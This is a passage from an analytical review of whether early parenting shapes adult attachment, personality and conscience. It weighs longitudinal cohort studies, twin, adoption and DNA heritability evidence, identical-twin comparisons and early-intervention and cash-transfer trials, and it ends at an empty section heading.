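Most other studies that reach adulthood measure the outcome only once, so they can show that a link exists at thirty but not whether it is fading. The most thorough of these is *A Prospective Longitudinal Study of the Associations Between Childhood and Adolescent Interpersonal Experiences* (Dugan, Kunkel and colleagues, 2025), which followed 705 members of the NICHD cohort to an average age of 28.6. Participants filled in questionnaires about how anxious or avoidant they were in close relationships generally and with their mother, father, partner and best friend. Other researchers reviewed the analysis plan before anyone saw the results, which makes selective reporting much less likely.

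The quality of the relationship with the mother in childhood weakly predicted adult attachment in every kind of relationship, typically explaining about 3% of the variance (a correlation of .17). Only five of the ten links between observed sensitivity and adult attachment remained after controlling for family income, ethnicity, sex and the mother's education. The links with attachment to the mother and to a romantic partner remained, but those with attachment in general did not.

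Dugan and colleagues describe these as effects of "early levels" of care, but each child's level summarises care from six months to fifteen years. It is the height of a line fitted through nine observations of the mother, taken in the middle of that period, at around age six. The study therefore supports a small link between care over the whole of childhood and adult attachment, but provides little evidence about the first three years in particular.

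Relationships later in childhood often predicted more than early care did. The quality of friendships between about ages nine and eighteen explained 9% of the variance in general avoidance, and 10 to 11% in avoidance of partners and best friends. Mothers' warmth and hostility between sixth grade and age eighteen explained about 6% of the variance on average, and 8 to 30% for attachment to the mother.

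This comparison is biased toward the later relationships, however. Participants rated their own friendships and their mothers' warmth, and then rated their own attachment as adults. Someone who tends to see other people as cold will give low scores both times. Trained observers rated maternal sensitivity, so this tendency couldn't inflate its link to adult attachment. The results give reason to doubt that the earliest relationship outweighs all later ones, but they can't show that friends matter three times as much as mothers.

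### Infant attachment and the Big Five

Young, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood attachment and adult personality*, looked for a link between infant attachment, as measured by the Strange Situation, and the Big Five personality traits in adulthood. They counted how often each of 152 members of the Minnesota cohort had been rated secure at 12 and 18 months (never, once or twice), and compared this with a personality questionnaire at age 32. Combining two tests gives a less noisy measure of infant attachment than the usual single test.

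| Trait at 32 | Standardised link with infant security |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .24 |
| Conscientiousness | .17 |
| Neuroticism | −.20 |
| Extraversion | .09 (not significant) |
| Openness | −.09 (not significant) |

The researchers had predicted this pattern, which involves the two traits closest to moral character. On a five-point scale of agreeableness, people who had been secure both times scored nearly 0.4 points higher than people who had never been secure, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. That is surprisingly large after thirty years, and larger than most of the differences between the temperament groups in Dunedin.

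The estimates are also uncertain. With 152 people, the margin of error runs from about .06 to .37 for the simple correlation with agreeableness (.22), and from about .02 to .33 for conscientiousness (.18). The controls covered the mother's education and social position and the child's sex and ethnicity, but not genes or later care. Participants also rated their own personalities. Until another cohort shows the same pattern, the true links are probably smaller than these estimates.

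Young and colleagues also looked for what might explain how infant security affects adult personality, but found nothing that did. Infant security barely predicted security in the adult attachment interview, and the interview results did not predict personality. If Bowlby was right about working models, infant security should have made people more secure in the interview, and this security should have made them more agreeable and less neurotic. Psychological symptoms in the participants' twenties did predict personality, but they did not explain the link with infancy either.

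The researchers suggest that early care may instead set up biological systems that regulate emotion, and compare this to experiments in which rat pups that received better maternal care grew up less reactive to stress. They may be right, but failing to find a psychological explanation is not evidence for a biological one, since the search could also have failed because the correlation was partly due to chance or genes.

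### Conscience

None of these outcomes directly measures whether someone behaves well when nobody is watching. The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has come closest to testing that in young children. In her studies an experimenter tells a child not to touch some attractive toys and then leaves the room, or sets up a game that the child can win only by cheating. In another test the child believes she has damaged something precious, and observers record how guilty she seems. Kochanska combines several such tests, which is sensible because Hartshorne and May found that honesty in one situation only weakly predicted honesty in another.

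Kochanska's main measure of early care is "mutually responsive orientation", a relationship in which mother and child respond readily to each other and enjoy each other's company. Toddlers with this kind of relationship tended to show a stronger conscience at preschool and early school age. She proposes that a child who is happy to cooperate with her mother comes to accept her mother's rules as her own, and so keeps them without supervision. A child who obeys only out of fear of punishment has no reason to obey once her mother leaves the room.

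In 1997 Kochanska reported that how children developed a conscience depended on their temperament. Fearful toddlers developed a stronger conscience if their mothers used gentle discipline. Gentle discipline made little difference for fearless toddlers, probably because mild disapproval didn't bother them. A secure and responsive relationship with the mother better predicted their conscience. An average correlation between one kind of care and later conscience could therefore combine a stronger link in some children with no link in others.

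This is better evidence about moral character than a school test or a questionnaire on attachment, but it covers a few years of childhood in samples of roughly a hundred families. Mothers also pass on genes that may affect both their patience and their children's self-control. To find out whether the link with conscience fades, researchers would have to test the same people again as teenagers and adults. They would need new tests, because a forbidden toy would not tempt an adult, and evidence that the new tests measure the same disposition as the old ones.

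## What twin and adoption studies say about the family home

Studies of twins and adopted children can separate the effects of a mother's care from those of her genes, which the Minnesota and NICHD cohorts can't do. In adults, genetic differences typically account for 30 to 60% of the differences in personality, and growing up in the same home accounts for almost none. The psychologists Sandra Scarr and Judith Rich Harris argued from results like these that ordinary parents do little to shape their children's adult personalities. The results are strong evidence against a large effect of the home, but they don't rule out modest effects of parenting.

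### How the twin method works

Identical twins (monozygotic, or MZ) have almost the same DNA. Fraternal twins (dizygotic, or DZ) share on average half of the genes that differ between people, like other siblings. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason.

The standard model divides the variance in a trait into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share that goes with genetic differences, which is the trait's heritability. C, the shared environment, covers anything apart from genes that makes children in the same home alike. E, the nonshared environment, covers anything that makes them different, including illnesses, separate friends, luck and errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, while fraternal twins have all of C but only half of A:

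rMZ = A + C

rDZ = A/2 + C

Subtracting one line from the other leaves half of A, and the rest follows:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose conscientiousness correlates at .45 between identical twins and at .23 between fraternal twins. Then the share of variance due to genes (A) is .44, the share due to shared environment (C) is .01, and the share due to unshared environment and measurement error (E) is .55, which is a typical result for adult personality. If the fraternal twins had correlated at .35 instead, A would be only .20 and C would be .25. So if the home had a strong influence, fraternal twins would be nearly as alike as identical twins.

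Much of E, the variance that twin studies attribute to nonshared environment, may be measurement error. If the questionnaire has a reliability of .78, the average in Briley and Tucker-Drob's studies, then measurement error accounts for .22 of E's .55, leaving .33 for real experiences and chance.

Estimates of C from single studies are also imprecise. With 500 pairs of each kind, the margin of error around the .01 in this example is about ±.18, so the home could account for anywhere from none to nearly a fifth of the differences.

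### What the pooled studies found

*Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* describes a 1976 study by Loehlin and Nichols that included personality data on 850 pairs of twins. They noted a "curious uniformity": identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins by about the same amount on almost everything. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer later made it his "first law" of behaviour genetics that all behavioural traits are heritable.

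*Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015), the largest survey of twin research, combined 2,748 publications on 17,804 traits. According to *Missing compared to what?*, genes accounted for 49% of the variation on average and the shared environment for 17%. These averages cover every kind of human trait, so they are not estimates for personality. For cognitive traits, the shared environment accounted for 10% or 18%, depending on the method. This fits the cohort finding that early maternal sensitivity predicts school success better than it predicts social success.

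*Heritability of personality* (Vukasović and Bratko, 2015) pooled 62 results from more than 100,000 people and put heritability at 40%. *Personality Genomics*, a review by Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), gives a range of 30 to 60% and reports that shared-environment effects are typically absent. The same seems to be true of honesty. *Nuanced HEXACO* examined twins' answers to individual items from a questionnaire that measures honesty-humility and five other broad traits. The median estimate for the shared environment was zero in each of the four countries studied (Croatia, Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom), though it was as high as .31 for a few items.

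Tucker-Drob and Briley (2015) argue that a single figure for heritability hides how it changes with age. In their 2014 meta-analysis, heritability was nearly 70% around birth and 47% at thirty. They were less sure about the ages in between, because a smooth curve gave 59% at fifteen and straight lines gave about 48%. After they removed measurement error, the environment's share rose from roughly 20% in early childhood to more than 30% at thirty.

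The environment explains the smallest share of the differences between people in early childhood, when infant determinists would expect its share to be large. Its contribution to stability is also smallest then. But the early figures may be misleading, because parents usually rate young twins. A mother who calls one fraternal twin "the lively one" and the other "the quiet one" may exaggerate a small difference. That lowers the correlation between fraternal twins and makes the trait look more heritable than it is.

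### Evidence from adoption

Adoption studies offer a more direct test because unrelated children who grow up in the same adoptive home share C but not A, so the correlation between them is an estimate of C. Schwaba and colleagues report that growing up in the same household does not tend to make people more alike in personality, whether or not they are related. Adoption evidence is scarcer than twin evidence, though. Of the 21,057 sibling pairs in Briley and Tucker-Drob's analysis, only 44 were unrelated children who grew up together, and only 59 were identical twins who grew up apart.

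Vukasović and Bratko also found lower estimates of heritability in adoption and family studies, which averaged 22%, than in twin studies, which averaged 47%. *The genetics of neuroticism* reports that they attributed the gap to nonadditive genetic effects, which depend on particular combinations of genes. Identical twins inherit the same combinations, but a parent and child rarely do, so studies of parents and children miss most of these effects. Another possibility is that identical twins rate themselves as more alike than they are.

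The home influences some kinds of behaviour more clearly than it influences personality. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes*, a review of studies that take genes into account, found that children of involved and supportive adoptive parents were less likely to use drugs or alcohol. Children who grew up with adoptive parents also had a lower risk of drug abuse than siblings who did not. The review found that parents seemed to pass on one personality trait, neuroticism, through the environment. Schwaba and colleagues also note somewhat stronger effects of the shared environment on rule-breaking and depressive symptoms than on the Big Five. Since rule-breaking is closer to moral character than extraversion is, the near-zero figure for personality may understate how much the home affects character.

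### Evidence from DNA

Researchers can now look for genetic influences directly in DNA. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) combined data from 46 cohorts, with 611,037 to 1.14 million people for each of the Big Five traits. It identified 1,260 genetic variants associated with personality, each with a tiny effect. Together, common variants explained only 4.8 to 9.3% of the variance in each trait, or 9.3 to 13.3% when the questionnaires were of typical reliability.

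That is far below the estimates from twins. Some gap was likely, because the DNA studies leave out most rare variants and all effects of variants in combination, and many use very short questionnaires. The twin figures may also be too high, as Michel Nivard, a geneticist and co-author of the study, suggests in Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*.

The same study compared siblings' DNA as a new test of the home's influence. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so genetic differences between siblings resemble a randomised experiment. If outgoing parents made their children outgoing by filling the house with guests, genes for extraversion would predict the trait better among unrelated people than between siblings, because unrelated people with more of those genes would also tend to come from livelier homes. For the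 Big Five, the genetic associations were nearly the same in both comparisons. Nivard told Live Science that the team had "basically been able to rule out" any simple social process by which parents directly influence personality.

I think that goes too far. The comparison can detect a parent's influence only if that influence is correlated with the genetic variants in the study. If a father learned patience from his own stepfather, and his patience made his children kinder, the comparison would not detect that effect.

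### The argument of Scarr and Harris

Scarr argued in 1992 that differences between ordinary, good-enough families have little lasting effect on children. Harris reached a similar conclusion in *The Nurture Assumption* (1998), where she proposed that children learn how to behave outside the home mainly from other children. Their shared argument runs roughly like this:

1. The shared environment has almost no effect on adult personality.
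2. Parenting is part of the shared environment.
3. So differences in ordinary parenting have almost no effect on adult personality.

The estimate of almost no shared environment depends on assumptions, and nonadditive genetic effects are the most serious threat to it. Suppose combinations of genes account for a share D of the variance. In the simplest case, fraternal twins have only a quarter of D in common, so the formula for C underestimates it by D/2. The correlations in the earlier example, .45 and .23, fit a C of .01 with no D, but they fit equally well if A is .17, D is .18 and C is .10. Identical twins are often more than twice as alike in personality as fraternal twins, which suggests that D is real. Unrelated adoptive siblings are the best check because they share neither A nor D, and they too show little resemblance.

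*Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* lists other assumptions, including that identical twins' environments are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. If having the same friends and haircut added .05 to the identical twins' correlation, the formulas would overstate A by .10 and understate C by .05. Parents may also treat identical twins alike because the twins' genes make them behave alike, but this does not break the assumption. Another assumption is that people don't choose partners who resemble them genetically. If they did, fraternal twins would share more than half of the relevant genes and C would look too large. The 2026 DNA study found very little of this for personality, so it can't be distorting the estimate of C much.

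The premise that parenting belongs to the shared environment is weaker. Mothers commonly treat siblings differently, and these differences count as nonshared environment (E), as Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parenting in Childhood Predicts Personality in Early Adulthood*, a study of identical twins whose mothers treated them differently. *Maternal parenting and the development of adolescent self‐esteem* cites pooled estimates that children's own genes account for about 26% of the differences in how warm they find their parents, and the nonshared environment for about 34%. The shared environment accounts for only the remaining 40% or so, and for about 33% of the differences in parental control.

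Even when parents treat two children identically, the effects may differ. Given Kochanska's findings on conscience, for example, a mother's gentle discipline may strengthen the conscience of a fearful girl but not that of her fearless brother, making the two less alike. Twin researchers define the shared environment by its effects, so anything that makes siblings different counts as nonshared, even if both experienced it.

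Defenders of Scarr and Harris can fairly reply that if warm parenting made most children kinder, siblings with the same warm parents should end up somewhat alike, even if the parents had a favourite. The estimate of shared environmental influence (C) should therefore be above zero, but perhaps only slightly. If the whole Minnesota correlation of .17 between early maternal sensitivity and social competence were causal, sensitivity would account for about 3% of the variance. If siblings shared only 40% of the variation in sensitivity, as with warmth, it would add about one percentage point to C, which most twin studies could not distinguish from zero.

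If the shared environment (C) explains no more than 5% of the variation in a trait, then everything about a home that affects siblings in the same way, from income to parental kindness, has a combined correlation of at most about .22 with that trait. Someone from the better half of homes would then have at most about a 57% chance of being in the better half on the trait. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that parents generally make their children what they are.

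The conclusion also applies only to the kinds of homes studied. Scarr accepted this, since she was writing about ordinary families and thought extremely bad ones did harm. Families who volunteer for research are often better educated than average, and adoption agencies screen parents. If every child in a sample had an equally kind home, kindness at home would add nothing to C, even if all of the children would have suffered badly without it.

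Harris's theory that other children shape a child's character needs separate evidence, because a small shared-environment effect (C) and a large nonshared one (E) could also result from illness, luck or unequal treatment by parents.

### How children's genes affect their parents

Parents shout more at an irritable toddler than at a placid one, and part of the irritability is genetic. Psychologists call any link between people's genes and their surroundings a gene-environment correlation. This kind is called evocative, because the child evokes the treatment. In a passive correlation, parents supply both the genes and a matching home, as when anxious parents raise a child in an anxious household. In an active correlation, people choose surroundings that suit them, as when a sociable teenager goes to more parties.

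To measure evocation, researchers treat the parenting each twin receives as a trait of that twin. *Etiological Influences on Perceptions of Parenting* uses this design. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the children's genes must be influencing the parents, or at least how the children see them. The figures of 26% for warmth and 23% for control are estimates of this genetic influence.

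The twin model counts the effects of evoked treatment as genetic. If Nora's inherited easy temper made her mother patient, the model would count any calming effect of that patience as genetic. According to Schwaba and colleagues, the same is true when genes have different effects in different homes. If a genetic taste for thrills leads to antisocial behaviour mainly in permissive families, the model counts this effect as genetic, although stricter parents might have prevented the behaviour.

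*Why does perceived parenting in adolescence predict maladaptive personality in adulthood?* (2025) shows how much genes may contribute to the link between reported parenting and later personality. It followed 1,094 pairs of Minnesota twins, a separate sample from the cohort of mothers in poverty. At 14 the twins described how their parents treated them, and at 24 or 34 they rated themselves on maladaptive traits, the extreme forms of personality that clinicians associate with personality disorders. Many aspects of the reported parenting predicted these traits. The genetic correlations ranged from .22 to .55, which means that some of the same genetic differences were associated with both the reported parenting and the traits. The nonshared correlations, which reflect whether the twin who reported worse parenting also had more of these traits, were only .10 to .15.

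Genetic and nonshared correlations each relate only one part of the parenting measure to the same part of the adult trait. Multiplying each correlation by the square roots of that part's shares of the variance in the two measures gives its contribution to the ordinary correlation. If heritability were 26% for the parenting and 45% for the adult trait, the genetic part would add between .08 and .19. If the nonshared shares were 34% and 55%, the nonshared part would add only .04 to .06. A study that ignored genes would therefore attribute to parenting a correlation that is mostly genetic.

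It is less clear how the genes produce that correlation. A hostile teenager may provoke harsh treatment and become a hostile adult, or someone with a gloomy temperament may describe both her parents and herself bleakly. The twins were also fourteen when they described their parents, so the study can't show what happened in their first years.

### Attachment in twins

If the shared environment matters anywhere, it should matter for attachment in infancy, because according to attachment theory, a mother's sensitivity makes all her children more secure. Twin studies of infants and preschoolers mostly support an effect of the shared environment on attachment, but this effect seems to disappear as children grow up.

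| Age | Pairs of twins | Genes | Shared environment | Nonshared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 160 | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| 2 | 207 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 3½ | 110 | 14% | 32% | 53% |
| 8 to 11 | 415 | 31% | 7% | 62% |
| 15 | 551 | 38% | 0% | 62% |

The result at age one comes from a study by Bokhorst and colleagues that used the Strange Situation. Much of the shared-environment effect in that study overlapped with observed maternal sensitivity, as Bowlby and Ainsworth would have predicted. The studies at two and three and a half used other tests, and *Environmental and genetic influences on early attachment* warns that all the early studies were too small to detect modest genetic effects. In the largest of them, with 485 pairs of toddlers, estimated heritability was 17%, but a model without genetic effects fitted the data equally well.

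The results at fifteen are very different. Fearon, Shmueli-Goetz and colleagues (2013), in *Genetic and environmental influences on adolescent attachment*, interviewed twins about their parents and scored how coherently the twins talked. Identical twins' scores correlated at .42 and fraternal twins' at .20. The simple formulas put C, the share of variance due to shared environment, at −.02. A share of variance can't be negative, so the fitted model set it to zero.

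In *Heritability of children's Secure Base Script Knowledge in middle childhood*, Runze, Witte and colleagues (2024) tested children at the ages in between by asking them to tell stories in which someone might need help. They report a heritability of 38%, but the model they used for that estimate left out the shared environment. A model that left out genes instead did not fit significantly worse than the full model (p = .081), so the study can't show whether genes or the shared environment make twins alike at that age.

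One explanation is that the home's early effect on attachment fades, as the revisionist model predicts. Fearon and colleagues suggest that children's genes increasingly influence how they think about relationships, and perhaps how their parents treat them. The tests also change with age, and a teenager's interview depends on reflection and speech, which may be more heritable than a baby's behaviour. Verbal ability does not seem to be the whole reason, since controlling for verbal IQ in the younger children lowered heritability only from 38% to 35%. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same twins from infancy to their teens.

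The home also affects traits other than attachment early in life. *Heritability of Psychological Traits and Developmental Milestones in Infancy* (Austerberry, Mateen and colleagues, 2022) pooled 139 studies of almost 80,000 infant twins and found moderate to high shared-environment estimates for a range of traits. Evidently, a home can make small children alike in ways that no longer show in their adult personalities.

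### The gloomy prospect

If genes explain about half of the differences in personality and shared homes explain almost none, something else must explain the rest. In 1987 the behavioural geneticists Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels asked why children from the same family are so different, and urged researchers to measure the experiences siblings do not share. They also raised the "gloomy prospect" that the important experiences might be unsystematic events, such as an illness, a chance friendship or a remark at the wrong moment.

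Turkheimer came to think that the gloomy prospect was largely true. In 2000 he and Mary Waldron reviewed studies that had directly measured siblings' differing experiences, and found that differences in how parents treated siblings typically accounted for only about 2% of the differences in how they turned out. He argued that the effects of experience depend so much on the person and the moment that they may never add up to general rules, not that experience is unimportant. For example, moving to a new town at seven might make one girl resilient and her sister withdrawn.

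On this view, early experience could have changed a particular person a great deal, but nobody could have predicted how. This is close to Michael Lewis's view that accidents redirect lives. It would also explain why correlations between early care and later character are so small, although they would also be small if early care had little effect on anybody.

The prospect is slightly less gloomy than it sounds, because an effect that accounts for 2% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about .14, close to many of the links between early care and adult outcomes. The nonshared environment (E) also cannot all be temporary noise, because environmental differences in personality become highly stable in adults. But some of these differences may begin inside the body, since E includes random biological events such as mutations that arise in one twin after conception.

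### Why heritable traits can still change

Heritability is the genetic variance in a population divided by the total variance. It describes the differences between people under the conditions they live in, so it can change even if nobody's genes do. If a government gave all children equally good homes and schools, environmental differences would shrink and heritability would rise, though the children might all be better off.

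Heritability also doesn't limit how far the average can move. Height is about 80% heritable within a generation, yet average height in many countries rose by several centimetres during the twentieth century, mostly because of better food and health. A change that affects everyone equally doesn't alter correlations between twins or rank-order correlations.

Even when a difference is entirely genetic, an unusual environment may remove it. Children with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein, and on a normal diet they develop severe intellectual disability. A special diet started soon after birth largely prevents this. A twin study in which every child ate a normal diet could not have revealed the special diet's effect.

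A trait can be hard to change even if the environment accounts for much of it. If the relevant experiences are accidents, parents and governments can't arrange them. A high E might also consist largely of measurement error, which no kind of upbringing can alter.

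## Whether parenting causes later differences

The twin model counts unequal treatment of siblings as nonshared environment, so it can't show whether that treatment affects how they turn out. Researchers can test this by comparing identical twins whose mother is warmer towards one of them, or by offering help to randomly chosen families and seeing whether their children turn out differently. The best twin study suggests that a mother's affection between ages five and ten makes a small difference to her child's personality at eighteen. Trials show that parents can learn to respond better to their babies, and that this makes the babies more secure. A few early programmes seem to have reduced crime or raised college attendance decades later, but most effects of such programmes shrink within a few years.

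### Identical twins and unequal affection

Suppose Nora had an identical twin, Clara, and their mother spoke more warmly of Nora. If Nora grew up more conscientious than Clara, neither genes nor their parents' income, education or divorce could explain the difference, because the girls shared all of these. But something that happened to only one twin could. For example, a serious illness at three might have made Clara both harder to care for and less able to concentrate. Their mother's warmth might also have been a response to how the girls behaved.

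Wertz and colleagues used this design with 2,232 British twins. Raters scored how warmly each mother spoke about each child at five and at ten. They also scored her dissatisfaction with the child, which at its worst was open dislike. The researchers averaged these scores into one measure of affection. When the twins were eighteen, separate interviewers met the two members of each pair and rated them on adjectives such as "diligent" and "considerate". The interviewers knew nothing about the earlier results.

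The affection scores measure how warmly mothers spoke about their twins rather than how warmly they treated them. But the scores correlated at .42 with interviewers' observations of how the mothers behaved with the twins, which is good agreement for two such different measures.

The table gives the difference in each trait, in standard deviations, that went with one standard deviation more affection.

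| Trait at 18 | Whole cohort | Within fraternal pairs | Within identical pairs | Margin of error, identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .17 | .13 | .04 to .22 |
| Openness | .23 | .20 | .10 | .01 to .19 |
| Agreeableness | .18 | .10 | .13 | .03 to .23 |
| Extraversion | .12 | .11 | .06 | −.02 to .14 |
| Neuroticism | −.08 | −.11 | −.03 | −.12 to .08 |

Affection predicted all five traits in the whole cohort. Within pairs of identical twins, the links with extraversion and neuroticism were no longer statistically significant, and the link with conscientiousness was half as large. After a strict correction for testing five traits, only the link with conscientiousness would still be significant, and the link with agreeableness would narrowly miss.

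Even the effect on conscientiousness is small. Affection scores typically differed by about three-quarters of a standard deviation within pairs of identical twins, which would make the twin who received more affection about a tenth of a standard deviation more conscientious. By the median-split formula, applied to differences between twins, that twin would be the more conscientious in about 54 pairs out of 100. Wertz and her colleagues see their results as evidence against the "gloomy prospect" that the experiences siblings don't share have no systematic effects. That seems right, but affection accounts for only about 1% of the differences in conscientiousness between identical twins.

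Measurement error may have made the effect look smaller than it is, because it distorts differences between twins more than it distorts individual scores. If the affection score has a reliability of .75, noise makes up .25 of its total variance. Identical twins' scores correlated at .53, so .47 of the total variance lies within pairs. That .47 includes the .25 that is noise, so less than half of the measured difference between twins would be real. Correcting for this would raise the figure for conscientiousness from .13 to about .28 within pairs, and from .26 to about .35 in the whole cohort. On that assumption, genes and shared surroundings explain much less of the original link than they appear to in the table. The correction would also magnify any bias in the .13, so .28 isn't necessarily a better estimate.

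### Other explanations for the twin differences

Wertz and colleagues repeated the comparison of identical twins in several ways to test for other explanations.

| Version of the analysis | Openness | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | .10 | .13 | .13 |
| Personality rated by family members, mostly mothers and co-twins | .10 | .23 | .18 |
| Controlling for maltreatment up to age 12 | .10 | .13 | .13 |
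| Leaving out families with evidence of maltreatment | .09 (not significant) | .12 | .07 (not significant) |
| Controlling for behavioural and emotional problems at 5 | .10 | .12 | .15 |
| Controlling for family support at 18 | .10 | .13 | .12 |

The result for conscientiousness held in every version of the analysis. The larger figure from family members may be partly bias, since a mother who spoke more fondly of one twin at five may also give that twin a better report at eighteen. The result for agreeableness is less certain. It fell by about half when the researchers left out 147 families with evidence of physical or sexual abuse, so abuse may partly explain the link between affection and agreeableness. The smaller sample also makes that estimate imprecise.

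Cause and effect are hardest to separate for behaviour problems. Among identical twins, a child with one standard deviation more behaviour problems at five received .46 standard deviations less affection, a much stronger link than any between affection and adult personality. Misbehaviour may make a mother less affectionate, or her coldness may make a child misbehave. Controlling for these problems hardly changed the links between affection and adult personality, which counts against the idea that difficult children simply received less affection and stayed difficult. But this control removes only the differences that the questionnaires captured, and mothers supplied some of the answers.

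The team planned to control for temperament. But temperament at age five was unrelated to affection within identical twin pairs, so they added a control for behaviour problems as a stricter test. They made this change after seeing the first results, and they report both analyses.

The study also doesn't show when affection matters. A mother who preferred one twin at five may have done so since birth, or only since the children started school. The favoured twin reported hardly any more family support at eighteen, so current support is unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers had no comparable measure of affection during the teenage years. The study therefore supports an effect of parenting during childhood but provides little evidence about infancy. It also ends at eighteen, so the differences could fade by thirty.

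Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden (2018) applied the same logic to older people in *Using monozygotic twin differences to examine the relationship between parental affection*, but their evidence is weaker. They used data on 349 pairs of identical twins from an American survey of adults aged 24 to 75. The twin who remembered more affection from their parents also tended to describe their own personality more favourably, and affection from fathers seemed to matter more than affection from mothers. But the twins rated both their childhoods and themselves, so their general outlook may have influenced both ratings.

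### Teaching parents to respond to babies

A randomised trial assigns families by chance to receive a programme or not, so the two groups start out alike, on average, in genes, temperament and everything else. Trials can also start in infancy, whereas the British twin study started later.

One trial tests Jerome Kagan's suggestion that easy babies make their mothers look sensitive. In the Netherlands, Dymphna van den Boom selected 100 highly irritable newborns from poor families. When the babies were between six and nine months old, a visitor went to half of the homes three times to help the mothers notice and answer their babies' signals. The results, published in 1994, showed that more than twice as many babies in the visited group as in the other group were securely attached at twelve months. Since all the babies were irritable and the visits were assigned at random, temperament is a poor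 explanation for the difference.

Later estimates are more modest. In 2003 Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg and two colleagues pooled dozens of trials and found that such programmes raised parents' sensitivity by about a third of a standard deviation and children's attachment security by about a fifth of one. The trials are good evidence that sensitive care makes infants more secure, but they don't show that the children will be more trusting or kinder as adults, because attachment in infancy only weakly predicts attachment at eighteen.

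Following the children in these trials into adulthood would probably not settle the matter, because the trials are too small. Early sensitivity correlated at .17 with social competence in the Minnesota cohort. If that correlation were entirely causal, a programme that raised sensitivity by a third of a standard deviation would raise social competence by only about .06 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 5,000 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. A trial with a few hundred families could easily show no effect even if early care had all the influence that the cohort studies suggest.

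### Preschools and nurse visits

The most famous early trials changed more than parenting. The Perry Preschool project, which began in Ypsilanti, Michigan, in 1962, enrolled 123 Black children from poor families who had scored low on IQ tests. At three and four, 58 of them went to a preschool on weekday mornings, and a teacher visited their homes each week. The Abecedarian project in North Carolina enrolled 111 infants from poor families in the 1970s and gave about half of them full-time educational childcare from their first months until they were five.

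In Elmira, New York, David Olds and his colleagues tested home visits by nurses among 400 women expecting their first child. The nurses advised some of the women on health and childcare from pregnancy until the child was two.

| Programme | Skills and schooling | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Perry, ages 3 to 4 | IQ gain gone by about 8; 65% finished high school, against 45% of the comparison group | 36% arrested five or more times by 40, against 55% |
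| Abecedarian, infancy to 5 | IQ 4 to 5 points higher at 21; 23% had a college degree at 30, against 6% | No significant difference |
| Elmira nurse visits, pregnancy to 2 | No clear effect on finishing school | 10% of girls arrested by 19, against 30%; no such effect on boys |

These projects mostly recorded what people did rather than their personality. An arrest depends on income, neighbourhood and policing as well as character, and someone can finish a degree without being especially honest or kind. The evidence closest to character comes from Perry. James Heckman and two colleagues argued in 2013 that much of the programme's effect on crime came through a lasting reduction in aggressive and disruptive behaviour, which teachers had rated when the children were seven to nine.

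The differences in the table are large, but they come from very few people. Allowing for sampling error, the 19-point difference in Perry arrests could be anywhere from about 2 to 36 points. The Abecedarian difference in college degrees is about twelve graduates in one group against three in the other. Both projects also enrolled seriously disadvantaged children, and a similar programme might do less for children whose homes and childcare are already good.

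The care the comparison group receives matters for the same reason. A trial in England tested the American nurse programme with about 1,600 teenage first-time mothers and found no effect on any of its four main outcomes, which included birth weight and the child's emergency hospital visits by age two. English mothers already had free care from midwives and health visitors, so adding a nurse probably made less difference than it had in Elmira.

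These trials don't support a special role for infancy either. Perry started at age three and appears to have reduced crime, while Abecedarian started in the first months of life and had no clear effect on it. The groups were too small and the programmes too different to show that three is a better age. To test timing, researchers would have to randomly assign children to start the same programme at different ages.

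### Money for mothers of newborns

A much larger recent trial, Baby's First Years, tested whether money alone helps. It recruited 1,000 American mothers with incomes below the poverty line soon after they gave birth in 2018 and 2019, and randomly assigned each to receive either $333 or $20 a month to spend however she liked.

In *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development*, Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) found no statistically significant effect at age four on any of the seven outcomes they had chosen in advance. The four main outcomes are below.

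| Outcome at 4 | Effect of the larger payment, in standard deviations | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | −.03 | −.17 to .12 |
| Executive function | .06 | −.10 to .21 |
| Behavioural and emotional problems | .01 | −.12 to .14 |
| High-frequency brain activity | .10 | −.05 to .24 |

The researchers tested executive function, which is related to self-control, by having children switch between sorting pictures by shape and by colour. They had expected effects of at least .20. Given the results, an effect that large is unlikely for vocabulary and behaviour problems, but barely compatible with the data on executive function and brain activity. In the higher-payment group, 7.6% of children had clinically worrying levels of anxiety or low mood, compared with 4.3% of the others. This was the only significant difference among many additional comparisons, so it may well be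 due to chance.

The trial is a weak test of parenting because the money changed parenting little. Gennetian, Duncan and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of a monthly unconditional cash transfer starting at birth* that mothers who got the larger payment spent more money on their children and more time on early learning activities. But according to Noble and colleagues, the money did not reduce mothers' stress or improve their mental health or family relationships. If a mother's calm and attention are what shape character, a payment that leaves them unchanged is unlikely to have much effect.

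Noble and colleagues suggest other reasons for the lack of effect. The payments may have been too small, since they were 18% of the average mother's income at the start and inflation reduced their value. Pandemic aid also gave both groups far more money than usual in 2021. But the payments were as large as the tax credits and welfare payments that seemed to raise children's school achievement in earlier studies.

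Newer results concern the children's biology more than their behaviour. Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and Duncan (2026), in *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity*, found no difference in their main measures at age four, but an exploratory analysis found more activity in one frequency band. *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging*, a September 2026 report from Duke University's population research institute, describes a small effect on gene-regulating chemical markers linked to ageing. It adds that the trial has so far found no difference in the children's cognitive or behavioural development. The trial's July 2026 analysis plan includes follow-ups at ages six and eight, so an effect could still emerge.

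### Why the effects of programmes fade

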